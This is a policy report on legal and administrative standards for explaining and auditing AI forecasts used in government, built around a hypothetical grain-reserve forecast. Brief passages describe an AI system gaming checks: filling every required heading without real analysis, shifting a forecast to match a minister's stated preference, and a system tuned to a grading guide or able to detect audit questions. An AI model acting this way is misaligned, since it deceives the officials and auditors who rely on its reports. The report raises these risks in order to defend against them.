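Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020. The 2023 text, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires a department to assess a system's impact before using it and to give affected individuals "a meaningful explanation" of how and why a decision was made. Amendments in June 2025 added to the requirements on transparency, testing and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

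The directive applies only to administrative decisions, those that can affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a client, which can be a business or an individual. If the grain ministry were Canadian and its AI system recommended refusing one trader's import permit, the directive would apply even though an official made the final decision. It would not apply if the same system recommended spending $40 million on a national reserve. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts systems "supporting policy decisions" outside the directive, though the government asks departments to consider complying voluntarily.

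Voluntary compliance could be very useful. For systems with at least a moderate impact, a department must have outside experts review the system and must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before using the system. A published review of the grain system would give the public more information than Article 86 would give anyone in the EU. But the people who decide whether to commission the review might be reluctant to do so, because it could make their own advice look bad.

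Canada has also published a register of federal AI systems that is not limited to those used in administrative decisions. Officials compiled the basic first version from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The register may therefore contain little about some systems beyond what someone had already asked.

### Britain

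Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must give that person information about it, a chance to contest it, and access to a human reviewer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says all the Act's changes to data protection law are now in force. The changes do not extend these rights to policy decisions.

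The ICO's guidance on explaining AI is more detailed than the law. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation, mainly as ways to justify a result to the person affected. They also suit policy forecasts quite well, as the last column shows.

| Type | What it explains | For the grain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached this result | The base rate and the multipliers |
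| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The company, and the official who accepted the forecast |
| Data | What data the system used, and how | The record of sources |
| Fairness | Whether the system treats people equitably | Which households each option would leave short of bread |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | The calibration table for trade restrictions |
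| Impact | What effects the system has on individuals and society | Whether publishing the forecast would push up grain prices |

Each type has a process-based part, which shows that the organisation designed and used the system responsibly, and an outcome-based part, which gives the reasons for a particular result. A ministry could write a long process-based explanation without giving any reason for the 29%. The ICO also lists both auditors and the staff who rely on AI advice as audiences for an explanation. Its guidance gives them no legal right to one, but a ministry could use the six types as a checklist.

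The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closer to covering policy. Public bodies use this form to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools, including each tool's purpose, owner, data and human oversight. It has been compulsory for central government departments since 2024, under government policy rather than statute. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence a decision with public effect. The decision need not be about an individual, so a forecasting tool used in decisions about a national grain reserve could qualify.

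The record would still describe the tool in general and would not explain why one forecast was 29%. Departments were also slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January. The standard gives readers no right to be told why a record is missing.

### American rules for federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires extra safeguards when an AI output is "high-impact", meaning it is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes this category as centred on individuals' rights, safety, opportunities and access to services.

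The memo's definition is wider and includes significant effects on human health, public safety and "strategic assets or resources", whether or not the agency has made a decision about a particular person. Uses presumed to be high-impact include food safety mechanisms, the enforcement of trade restrictions and crime forecasting by police, which can change how officers patrol an entire district. An American agency that relied mainly on an AI forecast to decide whether to build a grain reserve might therefore have to treat the forecast as high-impact.

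It would then have to test the system before using it, assess its impact, have someone outside the development team review the assessment, monitor the results, and train the people who act on the output. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices. Much of this would help the ministry in the grain case. For instance, the independent reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk.

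The public would see much less. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually. They must also publish summaries when they exempt a use from the safeguards or decide that a listed use is not high-impact. But they do not have to publish the reasons for a particular output, and only individuals affected by a decision can appeal. An agency could also argue that a forecast was one consideration among many rather than a principal basis for its decision.

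### When a court can ask how a model works

American courts have for decades required a fuller explanation than this when an agency issues a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones. A court can strike down the rule if it is arbitrary or capricious. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Appeals courts have added that an agency using a predictive model must explain the model's assumptions and methods, and must defend the model in full if someone challenges it.

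A 2007 case about lorry drivers, *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, shows how this works. The agency had raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11 and let drivers work more hours in a week by resetting their weekly limit after 34 hours off. In its cost-benefit analysis, the agency used a model to estimate how the risk of a fatigue-related crash rose with each hour at the wheel. Partly from this estimate, it concluded that the costs of a 10-hour limit would exceed the benefits.

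The safety group Public Citizen and others challenged the rule, and the appeals court in Washington found two faults in the agency's use of the model:

- The agency had changed its method of estimating crash risk and revealed the new one only with the final rule, so nobody could comment on it.
- It had not explained important choices in the model. One was how it had combined the crash data for the longest drives, which affected the estimated risk in the eleventh hour. Another was why the model ignored fatigue that builds up over a week, although the new rule allowed longer weeks.

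The court struck down both the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour reset, but it did not decide that 11 hours was too dangerous. The agency brought both back within months with a new explanation, and the 11-hour limit still applies. So this doctrine can force an agency to reveal and defend its model, but the agency may keep the same policy.

Courts also defer considerably to agencies on technical predictions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

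European courts have occasionally ruled similarly. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a subsidy scheme for cotton because the governments that had adopted it could not show that they had considered the basic facts. The study used to predict whether farmers would keep growing cotton left out some of their labour costs. In 2008 the Court of Appeal in London ruled for the drug company Eisai against NICE, the body that advises the health service on which drugs to buy. NICE had let the company read the economic model behind its advice on a drug for Alzheimer's disease, but not run it. The court held that a fair consultation required giving the company a working version, which in effect gave it a right to perform its own sensitivity analysis.

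These cases are the best evidence that the law can require explanations of general rules and advice, as well as of decisions about individuals. The lorry rule applied to a whole industry, and NICE's advice affected patients throughout England and Wales. But the organisations that obtained the explanations had lawyers, experts and a direct stake in the outcome.

The legal requirements also depend on the form of the decision. Suppose an American agency ordered grain traders to hold larger stocks because of the 29% forecast. The traders could demand to see the base rate and multipliers, and object that the agency had counted the poor harvest twice. The agency would have to reply. If the agency instead bought the grain itself, it would not need to invite comments on the forecast, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to government contracts and property. If the president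 made the decision personally, the Act would not apply, because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency.

### What this could mean for rules drafted with AI

Federal agencies have begun to use language models to write rules as well as analyse them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation, which includes the agency that lost the lorry case, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's general counsel wanted rules that were "good enough".

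An agency could argue that using AI to draft a rule doesn't change how courts review it. Courts review the reasons an agency gives for a rule, and have never asked who wrote the first draft. If Gemini drafts a paragraph about crash risk and an official checks the studies behind it, the court can assess those studies as before. This is the argument for checking a rationale on its merits, and it is a good one as long as somebody does check. In the case of the teenage pregnancy policy with nonexistent citations, nobody had checked adequately.

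The argument is much weaker when the decision depends on the output itself. If a reserve pays for itself only above a 27% chance of a ban, an agency that cites a 29% forecast is relying on a model and would have to explain the assumptions and methods behind that number. If the forecast came from a system like AuditForecast, the agency could submit the base probability, the multipliers and the checks for double counting. If it came from an agent that read 200 sources and wrote down a number, the agency could describe the prompt and the agent's past record, but not how the model weighed the evidence. The agency might have to rely on tests instead, such as removing the report of a poor harvest and showing how far the forecast falls. It is unsettled whether such tests would satisfy a court.

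American law makes a similar distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has judged an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. In 2019 it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. An official who chose a policy first and then asked a chatbot to justify it would be doing what these rulings forbid. But a court will rarely find out, because it normally looks only at the record the agency submits and searches for hidden motives only when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

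In one lawsuit, a wider search revealed the prompts that government staff had given ChatGPT. Scholarly groups sued after the government cancelled more than a thousand grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025. Court filings from early 2026 show that staff had given ChatGPT short descriptions of projects and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The groups obtained the prompts because people had lost specific grants and could sue. If the staff had used the same prompt to decide what the agency should fund in future, finding anyone with the right to sue would have been much harder.

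AI can also filter the public comments that officials are supposed to read. The British government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into categories. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. English courts require public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously. If a grain trader pointed out the double counting and the tool filed the comment under "general concerns about prices", the minister might never learn of it. An official could find such errors by reading a random sample of responses in each category.

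### Secrecy, suppliers and missing records

Even someone with a right to an explanation may not get one. The company behind the grain system, for example, may regard its prompts and statistical correction as trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests instead of leaving the decision to the company.

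Governments can avoid much of this problem when they buy a system. The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires a department to keep the right to access and test proprietary software, and to let outside experts audit it. If an American agency can't access a model's code or data, OMB requires it to test the system in other ways, such as sending it questions and observing the answers. The agency can run an ablation test this way, but it can't examine the model's activations.

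Rules on buying AI may not cover every arrangement with a supplier. Privacy International reports that British officials describe their partnerships with AI companies as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". If a ministry obtained its forecasting system through such a partnership, it would have to negotiate access separately.

Classification is a harder obstacle to disclosure. A forecast of a foreign government's trade policy might well draw on embassy reports or intercepted messages. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. OMB's memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories. Canada's directive also excludes national security systems, but the government advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement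 that would not harm security. A ministry could similarly publish the grain forecast's base rate and harvest data while withholding the embassy's report.

Advice to ministers is often confidential even when it contains no secrets. The usual justification is that officials will give franker advice if they do not expect it to be published. This reason is weaker for an AI system, which has no career to protect. But publishing a minister's questions to the system would show which options the government was considering. For example, grain traders could profit from knowing that the government was about to buy grain.

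Canada's access law excludes most cabinet papers for 20 years. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold material on the development of policy if the public interest favours secrecy. But once the government has decided on a policy, departments can no longer withhold statistical information used as background to the decision on this ground. After the ministry announced the reserve, someone could therefore request the counts of past bans and the calibration table. It is less clear whether a probability chosen by a language model would count as statistical information.

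Suppliers can also change a model after the ministry has tested it. Under Canada's guide, an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities is a reason for a new impact assessment, but retraining that leaves those capabilities much the same is not. OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems for changes after deployment. Both rules depend on the agency noticing the change. If the ministry uses a model over the internet and the supplier replaces it, officials may see only that the forecast has moved from 29% to 24% and attribute the drop to good news. A ministry therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes, and should record the model's version with every forecast.

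A right to see records helps only if the records exist. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain ChatGPT conversations from the official work of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department had refused to release his whole history because it mixed personal and official use, but it released the official conversations after the magazine narrowed its request. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

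The case established that a minister's conversations with a chatbot can be official records. The request made both the questions and the answers public, which most AI laws would not have done, and it did not depend on Kyle having made a decision about anyone. But the conversations do not show whether the answer about small businesses influenced any policy. The magazine could obtain them only because the account had kept its history. If Kyle had deleted them before the request, or used a mode that saves nothing, the department might have had nothing to release.

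Few rules require anyone to keep such material for long enough to check a forecast. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Even if that duty applied to the grain system, the ministry could decide that six months was enough. The system gathered its evidence on 14 December 2026, so the ministry could delete that day's logs in mid-June 2027, two weeks before the end of the period the forecast covers.

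## How a government standard could be set and checked

As part of a wider standard for AI forecasts, a government could require its ministries to keep such logs until the outcome of the forecast is known. Much of that standard already exists in rules for human work. American and British intelligence analysts follow official standards when they write forecasts, and British officials follow separate guidance on the quality of the models used in government decisions.

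### The American intelligence standards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress demanded standards for intelligence analysis. In response, ODNI set out nine "tradecraft standards" in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also contains the scale of probability words. The last column of the table applies the standards to the 29% forecast of a grain export ban.

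| Standard | What analysts must do | For the grain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the sources and methods and how reliable they are | Trace the harvest claim to a single survey |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood and explain what makes it uncertain | Name the base rate as the main source of doubt |
| Assumptions | Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | Mark the harvest multiplier of 3 as a judgement, and give the forecast with 2 and 4 |
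| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes | Consider an export tax instead of a ban |
| Relevance | Address what the analysis means for the reader | Compare the forecast with the 27% at which a reserve pays for itself |
| Argument | Put the main message first, support each judgement and acknowledge contrary evidence | Count the harvest once, and include the trade agreement |
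| Change | Explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones | Separate the effect of news from that of a new model |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, and do not avoid hard ones | Give a probability that someone can score later |
| Visuals | Use charts or tables where they help | Show the multipliers in a table |

Most of this also applies to AI, and some of it is easier for software than for a person. Software can link every claim to a document, or compare this month's forecast with last month's, with almost no extra work.

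The standard on assumptions is harder to apply. A language model can list assumptions that had no effect on the 29%, so a reviewer has to change an assumption and rerun the system to see whether the result changes. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, examined whether AI can meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives, and called for the directive to be updated to make clear who owns the analysis. How to verify a language model's compliance is still a research question, which a US Air Force intelligence unit poses in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

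The directive also requires yearly training for human analysts and lets them complain in confidence to an ombuds if someone puts political pressure on their work. Political pressure can also reach an AI system, through the prompt. The ministry could test for this by asking the grain question twice, adding the second time that the minister wants to build the reserve. If the second forecast is higher by more than chance would explain, the system has violated the directive's rule that a preference for a policy must not influence the analysis. Officials would still need someone to report it to if they saw a colleague rewording the question until the system gave a convenient number.

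The directive requires analysts to describe their methods but was not written with language models in mind. A standard for AI would have to require analysts to report the model's version, the prompt, the number of runs and any statistical correction.

### How American agencies grade compliance

Every American intelligence agency must evaluate its own reports against the standards. ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies and prepares its findings for Congress. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the unpublished 26-page guide that sets out the method. Two evaluators agree on a grade for each standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and add written comments. A third person then checks their work. The accuracy standard has its own grades, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how analysts worded a judgement rather than whether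 it came true.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people give the same report the same score. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays received two hours of training and then each graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems over four days, spending about half an hour on each report. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports rather than the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is conventionally considered poor, 0.61 for the average of three raters, and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen.

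These figures closely follow a standard formula. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.366, the formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. It assumes that the raters make independent errors, so running one language model three times would not replace three people. Better wording can help as much as more raters. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the standard on visuals, which raters applied very differently, the reliability of three raters rose to 0.76. Keeping that standard and using six raters would have given 0.77.

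None of the raters had used the standards before, and real intelligence reports are more complicated than the invented ones. Experienced evaluators might agree more often, though real reports might reduce their agreement. Van Gelder, whose research group ran the study, sees grounds for "cautious optimism" about teams of three.

Raters can also agree on a score that is wrong. Some of the fifteen raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking, and one said it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could get a "fair" for giving a probability with no explanation, but lose marks for explaining one badly. Box-ticking would be a bigger problem with AI, because a language model can produce every required heading even when there is no analysis under it.

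There is some evidence that the grades reflect good reasoning, which *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes as one of the assumptions behind the directive. According to van Gelder, the grades in their study broadly matched the research team's own expert assessments. But good reasoning is only loosely related to the accuracy of a single forecast. Karvetski and colleagues' study of human rationales found a correlation of 0.19.

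Adding up the grades can also hide a serious flaw. With eight standards graded from 0 to 3, a report with terrible logic and full marks for everything else would score 21 out of 24. Multiplying the grades would fix this, but a report could then score zero just for lacking a chart. Van Gelder prefers a suggestion from Mark Burgman, one of the researchers, to use rules instead. For instance, a report could be excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good. A standard for AI forecasts could similarly fail any explanation whose double counting is large enough to reverse the advice.

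### Britain's intelligence standards and the Aqua Book

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA (2025), publishes a shorter list of standards for British intelligence, under which assessments must be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, PHIA heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. Each organisation can add its own detail, and a standard for AI would need plenty of it. For example, "auditable" means that analysts fully reference their work, but references alone are not enough for an AI forecast.

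The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the British government's guidance on the quality of its own analysis, from spreadsheets to AI. The 2025 edition added advice on "black box" models, whose workings people cannot see or easily understand. The guidance separates four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may hold several of these roles in a small project, but the analyst cannot also be the assurer. Under this rule, the official who ran the grain system could not also certify its forecast. A department remains responsible for the quality of work it buys from outside, so it could not leave all the checking to the supplier.

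Several kinds of records described in the book would suit AI forecasts. An assumptions log lists each assumption, its effect, how reliable it is, who made it and who approved it. For the grain forecast, the log would show that a language model chose the harvest multiplier of 3 and that a named official accepted it. An assurance statement describes the checks and the known limits. Analysts can also set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a review.

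The guidance requires analysis to be repeatable and allows for methods with an element of chance, but a standard for AI should specify how much results may vary between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the averages of two batches of ten runs should differ by less than about 3.5 points in 95% of cases. A larger gap would suggest that the supplier had changed the model or that the agent had found different evidence.

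### What British officials wanted from AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to extend the British intelligence standards to AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using invented results from an AI classifier.

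The officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to work out why. They were willing to let its results trigger an investigation, but wanted evidence from other sources before taking serious action. In the grain case, such officials might accept an AI system's finding from satellite images that the harvest had failed, but doubt its claim that the failure would cause a ban. The distinction is sensible because someone can check the first claim against a crop survey, while the second depends on what would have happened after a good harvest.

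Only a minority of participants asked for more technical detail. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommended explanations in layers, with a plain assessment for everyone and a technical annex on request. They also proposed training for officials and short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions.

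Accreditation would have two levels. A central programme would check that an AI system meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its biases are documented. Each organisation would then approve the system for a particular problem. This second approval matters for the grain ministry because a system's accuracy can vary by subject. The ministry would also need a rule for when approval lapses, because the supplier may replace the model.

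One idea in the study is for analysts to reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating. Officials would find this easy to read, but they could not tell whether a low rating came from poor accuracy or from runs that disagreed. The technical annex should at least report the two measures separately.

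Sixteen officials in one exercise are too few to show what officials in general want, and the researchers warn that people may act differently when someone is watching. The study dates from 2023–24, and the researchers expected officials to demand less reassurance as AI became more familiar.

Some of its themes appear in later guidance for British government analysts outside intelligence. Under the 2025 Aqua Book, the approver must sign off that the team has addressed the risks of a black-box model, and the commissioner may receive regular reports on the model's performance. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* makes analysts responsible for validating AI outputs and for the judgement that shapes advice to ministers. In the United States, the intelligence blog Ujasusi reports in *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* that the CIA expects AI to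 compare draft reports with the tradecraft standards while people make the final decision. This check would have little value if the same model had written the draft.

### A competition that judged explanations

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supplies in the American West, has already paid for explanations of forecasts and had experts judge them. It wanted seasonal forecasts of river flow that were more accurate and easier to explain. DrivenData's *Water Supply Forecast Rodeo*, a competition that ended in 2024, offered $500,000 in prizes, including $75,000 for explanation and communication.

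Entrants forecast how much water would flow past 26 sites. For each site they gave a middle estimate, a low one that the flow should exceed nine times in ten, and a high one that it should exceed one time in ten. The organisers scored accuracy with a measure that penalises errors on the unlikely side more heavily, so each unit of water above the high estimate counted nine times as much as each unit below it.

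For the explanation prize, entrants wrote short example summaries for water managers, like those that forecasting agencies publish. In *Clarification about "explainability"*, a user called jitters asked what the organisers meant by the term. The organisers suggested two questions: why does the forecast have these values, and why has it changed since the last one? They planned a judging panel that included both people who issue forecasts and people who use them. Moshontz and Qi report in *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages* that the judges assessed usefulness, clarity, rigour and innovation.

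The winner, Christoph Molnar, used Shapley values to explain the gap between the forecast and the historical average, the change since the previous forecast, and the width of the range. To explain the width, he treated the distance between the low and high estimates as the model's output and calculated how much each input added to it. A grain report could likewise explain why the forecast is 29% rather than the base rate of 10%, why it differs from last month's, and which inputs make the range so wide.

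The prizes for explanation followed a different order from the overall competition. Molnar came fourth overall, and the overall winner came fourth for explanation. An accurate model could still be explained well. Rasyid Ridha, whose model had the lowest error of the winners when tested on 20 past years, came third for explanation.

The competition is a good model for specifying an explanation because it named the readers, the questions and the criteria. It is less useful as a model for checking one, because the judges rated the summaries by reading them. The published results include no test of whether water managers made better decisions with the summaries or could spot an error. Rewarding innovation makes sense in a competition but not in a standard, since a minister who reads a forecast every month needs the same layout each time.

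### Tiers or one standard

It would be wasteful to check every forecast as thoroughly as the one behind a $40 million reserve. The Aqua Book says all analysis needs some assurance, and the amount should depend on the consequences of an error, the complexity of the work and how new the method is. A standard for AI forecasts could have three tiers.

| Tier | Example | What the ministry must do |
|---|---|---|
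| Low | An estimate of next month's grain price for an internal briefing | Record the exact forecast, sources and model version |
| Middle | A forecast that decides whether officials open talks with a second supplier | Also have an independent official check the base rate and the main claims |
| High | The 29% forecast behind the reserve | Also run removal tests, have three people review the explanation, and publish an assurance statement |

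Officials might put a forecast in a low tier to avoid the work. The Aqua Book allows less assurance when an analysis is only one part of the evidence. A ministry could use this as an excuse, much as an American agency can argue that an AI output was not the principal basis for its decision. Someone other than the commissioner should choose the tier, using a test that is hard to dispute. For example, a forecast could go into the high tier if the decision costs more than a fixed amount and the advice would change if the forecast moved within its plausible range. The grain forecast qualifies, since reasonable base rates put it anywhere from 16% to 47%, on both sides of the 27% break-even point.

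### A template or a test of use

A fixed template for explanations makes forecasts easy to compare, and a program can check that nothing is missing. But it can encourage people to fill in every section without explaining the forecast well. A government could instead test whether officials can use the explanation to predict how a forecast would change if its inputs changed, or to find a planted error. The British energy department already trains staff on a model with errors deliberately added.

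Testing every report in this way would take too long, so a ministry could use the template for every forecast and test only a sample of reports on officials once a year. If most of the officials failed to notice that the system had counted a harvest twice, the ministry would know to change the template, even if every report had complied with it.

### Built-in or after-the-fact explanation

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, that policy should distinguish between two kinds of model, especially where the stakes are high. Some models are simple enough for people to follow how they reach a result, so the explanation is built in. Others are black boxes, and a second method, such as a surrogate model, has to estimate afterwards what they did. Witzel and colleagues argue that policymakers often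 overlook this distinction. They judge an explanation by whether people can understand it and whether it is complete and correct.

The distinction is useful because an after-the-fact explanation can be plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its output. But Witzel and colleagues run a company that develops explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules. They also leave out generative AI, which includes the language models behind most new forecasting systems.

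A forecasting agent can fall between the two types. In AuditForecast, the base rate and multipliers produce the final probability, so that part of the explanation is built in. But a language model chooses the multipliers, and nobody can trace how it does so. A standard could require the supplier to label each part of an explanation as a step in the calculation or an account written afterwards, and require removal tests for the second kind. Hughes and colleagues sensibly warn that choosing a black box may add unnecessary risk when an explainable method can fully answer the question.

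### Who could check each item

Each item in the standard needs a check that it is possible to fail. The table lists a possible check for each item and who could carry it out.

| Required item | Check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact event and date | Two officials separately decide whether ten invented outcomes would count | The ministry |
| Probability | Score it after the event, together with many other forecasts | A central audit or statistics office |
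| Base rate and multipliers | Repeat the calculation, and try another period for the base rate | An analyst who did not run the system |
| Sources | Read the passages behind the largest multipliers and a random sample of the rest | An independent official |
| Written reasons | Remove a claim and rerun the system | An auditor, with the supplier's cooperation |
| Scenarios | Ask again in different words and count the new ones | The ministry, with outside experts |
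| Signposts | Compare the later forecast with the saved promise | The central office |
| Recommendation | Change the weights and find where the advice changes | The ministry's economists |
| Model version | Rerun old questions on saved documents | The supplier, with the ministry repeating a sample |

A central office could test a system's forecasts much faster than a single ministry could. The grain ministry, which gets one 80% warning a year, would need 61 years to test those warnings, but an office that pooled one such warning a year from each of twenty ministries would need about three. The pooled record would cover very different subjects, so it could show that the system was generally overconfident but not that it was reliable on export bans.

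The office could audit a random sample of forecasts rather than inspect them all. If it audited a tenth, a ministry that broke the standard in each of its 20 forecasts a year would have an 88% chance of being caught at least once. Britain's tax authority similarly has a small team that reviews a sample of its important models. An outside inspector can also examine whether organisations follow the standard. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023), the Pentagon's watchdog, evaluated how far three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command had trained staff in Directive 203 and put it into practice.

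### Public or confidential review

American intelligence agencies keep their reviews mostly internal, although Congress receives findings. British departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. They can leave a model out for reasons such as national security, commercial interests or unfinished policy, but must record the reason and get their director of analysis to agree. They can also leave out a model if people might change their behaviour once they knew about it. This exemption could apply to the grain system, because publicity might set off early buying.

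Publication can also help a department learn from a mistake. When England's Department for Education made an error in its school funding figures for 2024–25, it commissioned and published an outside review. A public record of failed checks would be as useful to other ministries that are considering buying the same forecasting system.

### Objections

Such a standard would require money and time. The 60 runs to test five claims in the grain forecast would cost only about $480. If each run took five minutes, running them one after another would take five hours, and running them in parallel would take much less. Human review would be slower. At the pace of Marcoci and colleagues' raters, three reviewers would spend a total of about an hour and a half on a short report, and a real report would take longer. In an emergency, the ministry may have to act before the checks are done. The Aqua Book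 allows urgent work to skip steps, but if there was too little time for proper checks, the assurance statement must include that fact.

A stricter standard could also push ministries towards systems that are easy to explain but less accurate. After-the-fact explanations avoid this problem because they leave the model unchanged. The evidence for a trade-off is mixed. Multiplying the odds was associated with better forecasts in AuditForecast but worse ones in Murphy's experiments, so the standard should not prescribe one formula. If the most accurate system is a black box, the ministry could use it alongside a transparent estimate and explain any gap that affects the decision. A black-box forecast of 35% and a transparent one of 29% both favour the reserve. If the black box gave 20%, officials would have to find out why the two differed before spending the money.

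The raters' experience with Directive 203 strongly supports the complaint about box-ticking. Van Gelder suggests that reviewers start from full marks and deduct points for specific faults, instead of adding points for each feature. An expert can do this quickly, and a heading with nothing useful beneath it earns no credit. But reviewers may overlook omissions, such as a scenario the system did not analyze, so they would still need the template as a reminder.

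Suppliers may try to game whatever the standard measures, for example by training a system on the grading guide. Keeping the guide secret, as American intelligence does, makes this harder but also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. A better defence is to rely on results that good writing cannot change, such as accuracy on future events and the effect of removing a claim. Even a removal test could be gamed if the supplier recognised the repeated questions as an audit. To prevent this, the auditor can mix the questions with ordinary requests or run them on a copy of the system that the supplier does not control.

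Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees an explanation, but not to skip the review. Officials with security clearance can check a forecast that relies on intercepted messages, and the ministry can publish that they did so and whether it passed. The company that supplies the AI system can protect commercial secrets in a similar way by letting an auditor test the system under a confidentiality agreement. Some information also needs to stay secret only for a limited time. The grain ministry has good reason to hide its forecast from traders while it is buying, but much less reason once it has checked the supplier's gazette on 15 July 2027. It could then publish the forecast, the reasons and the score.
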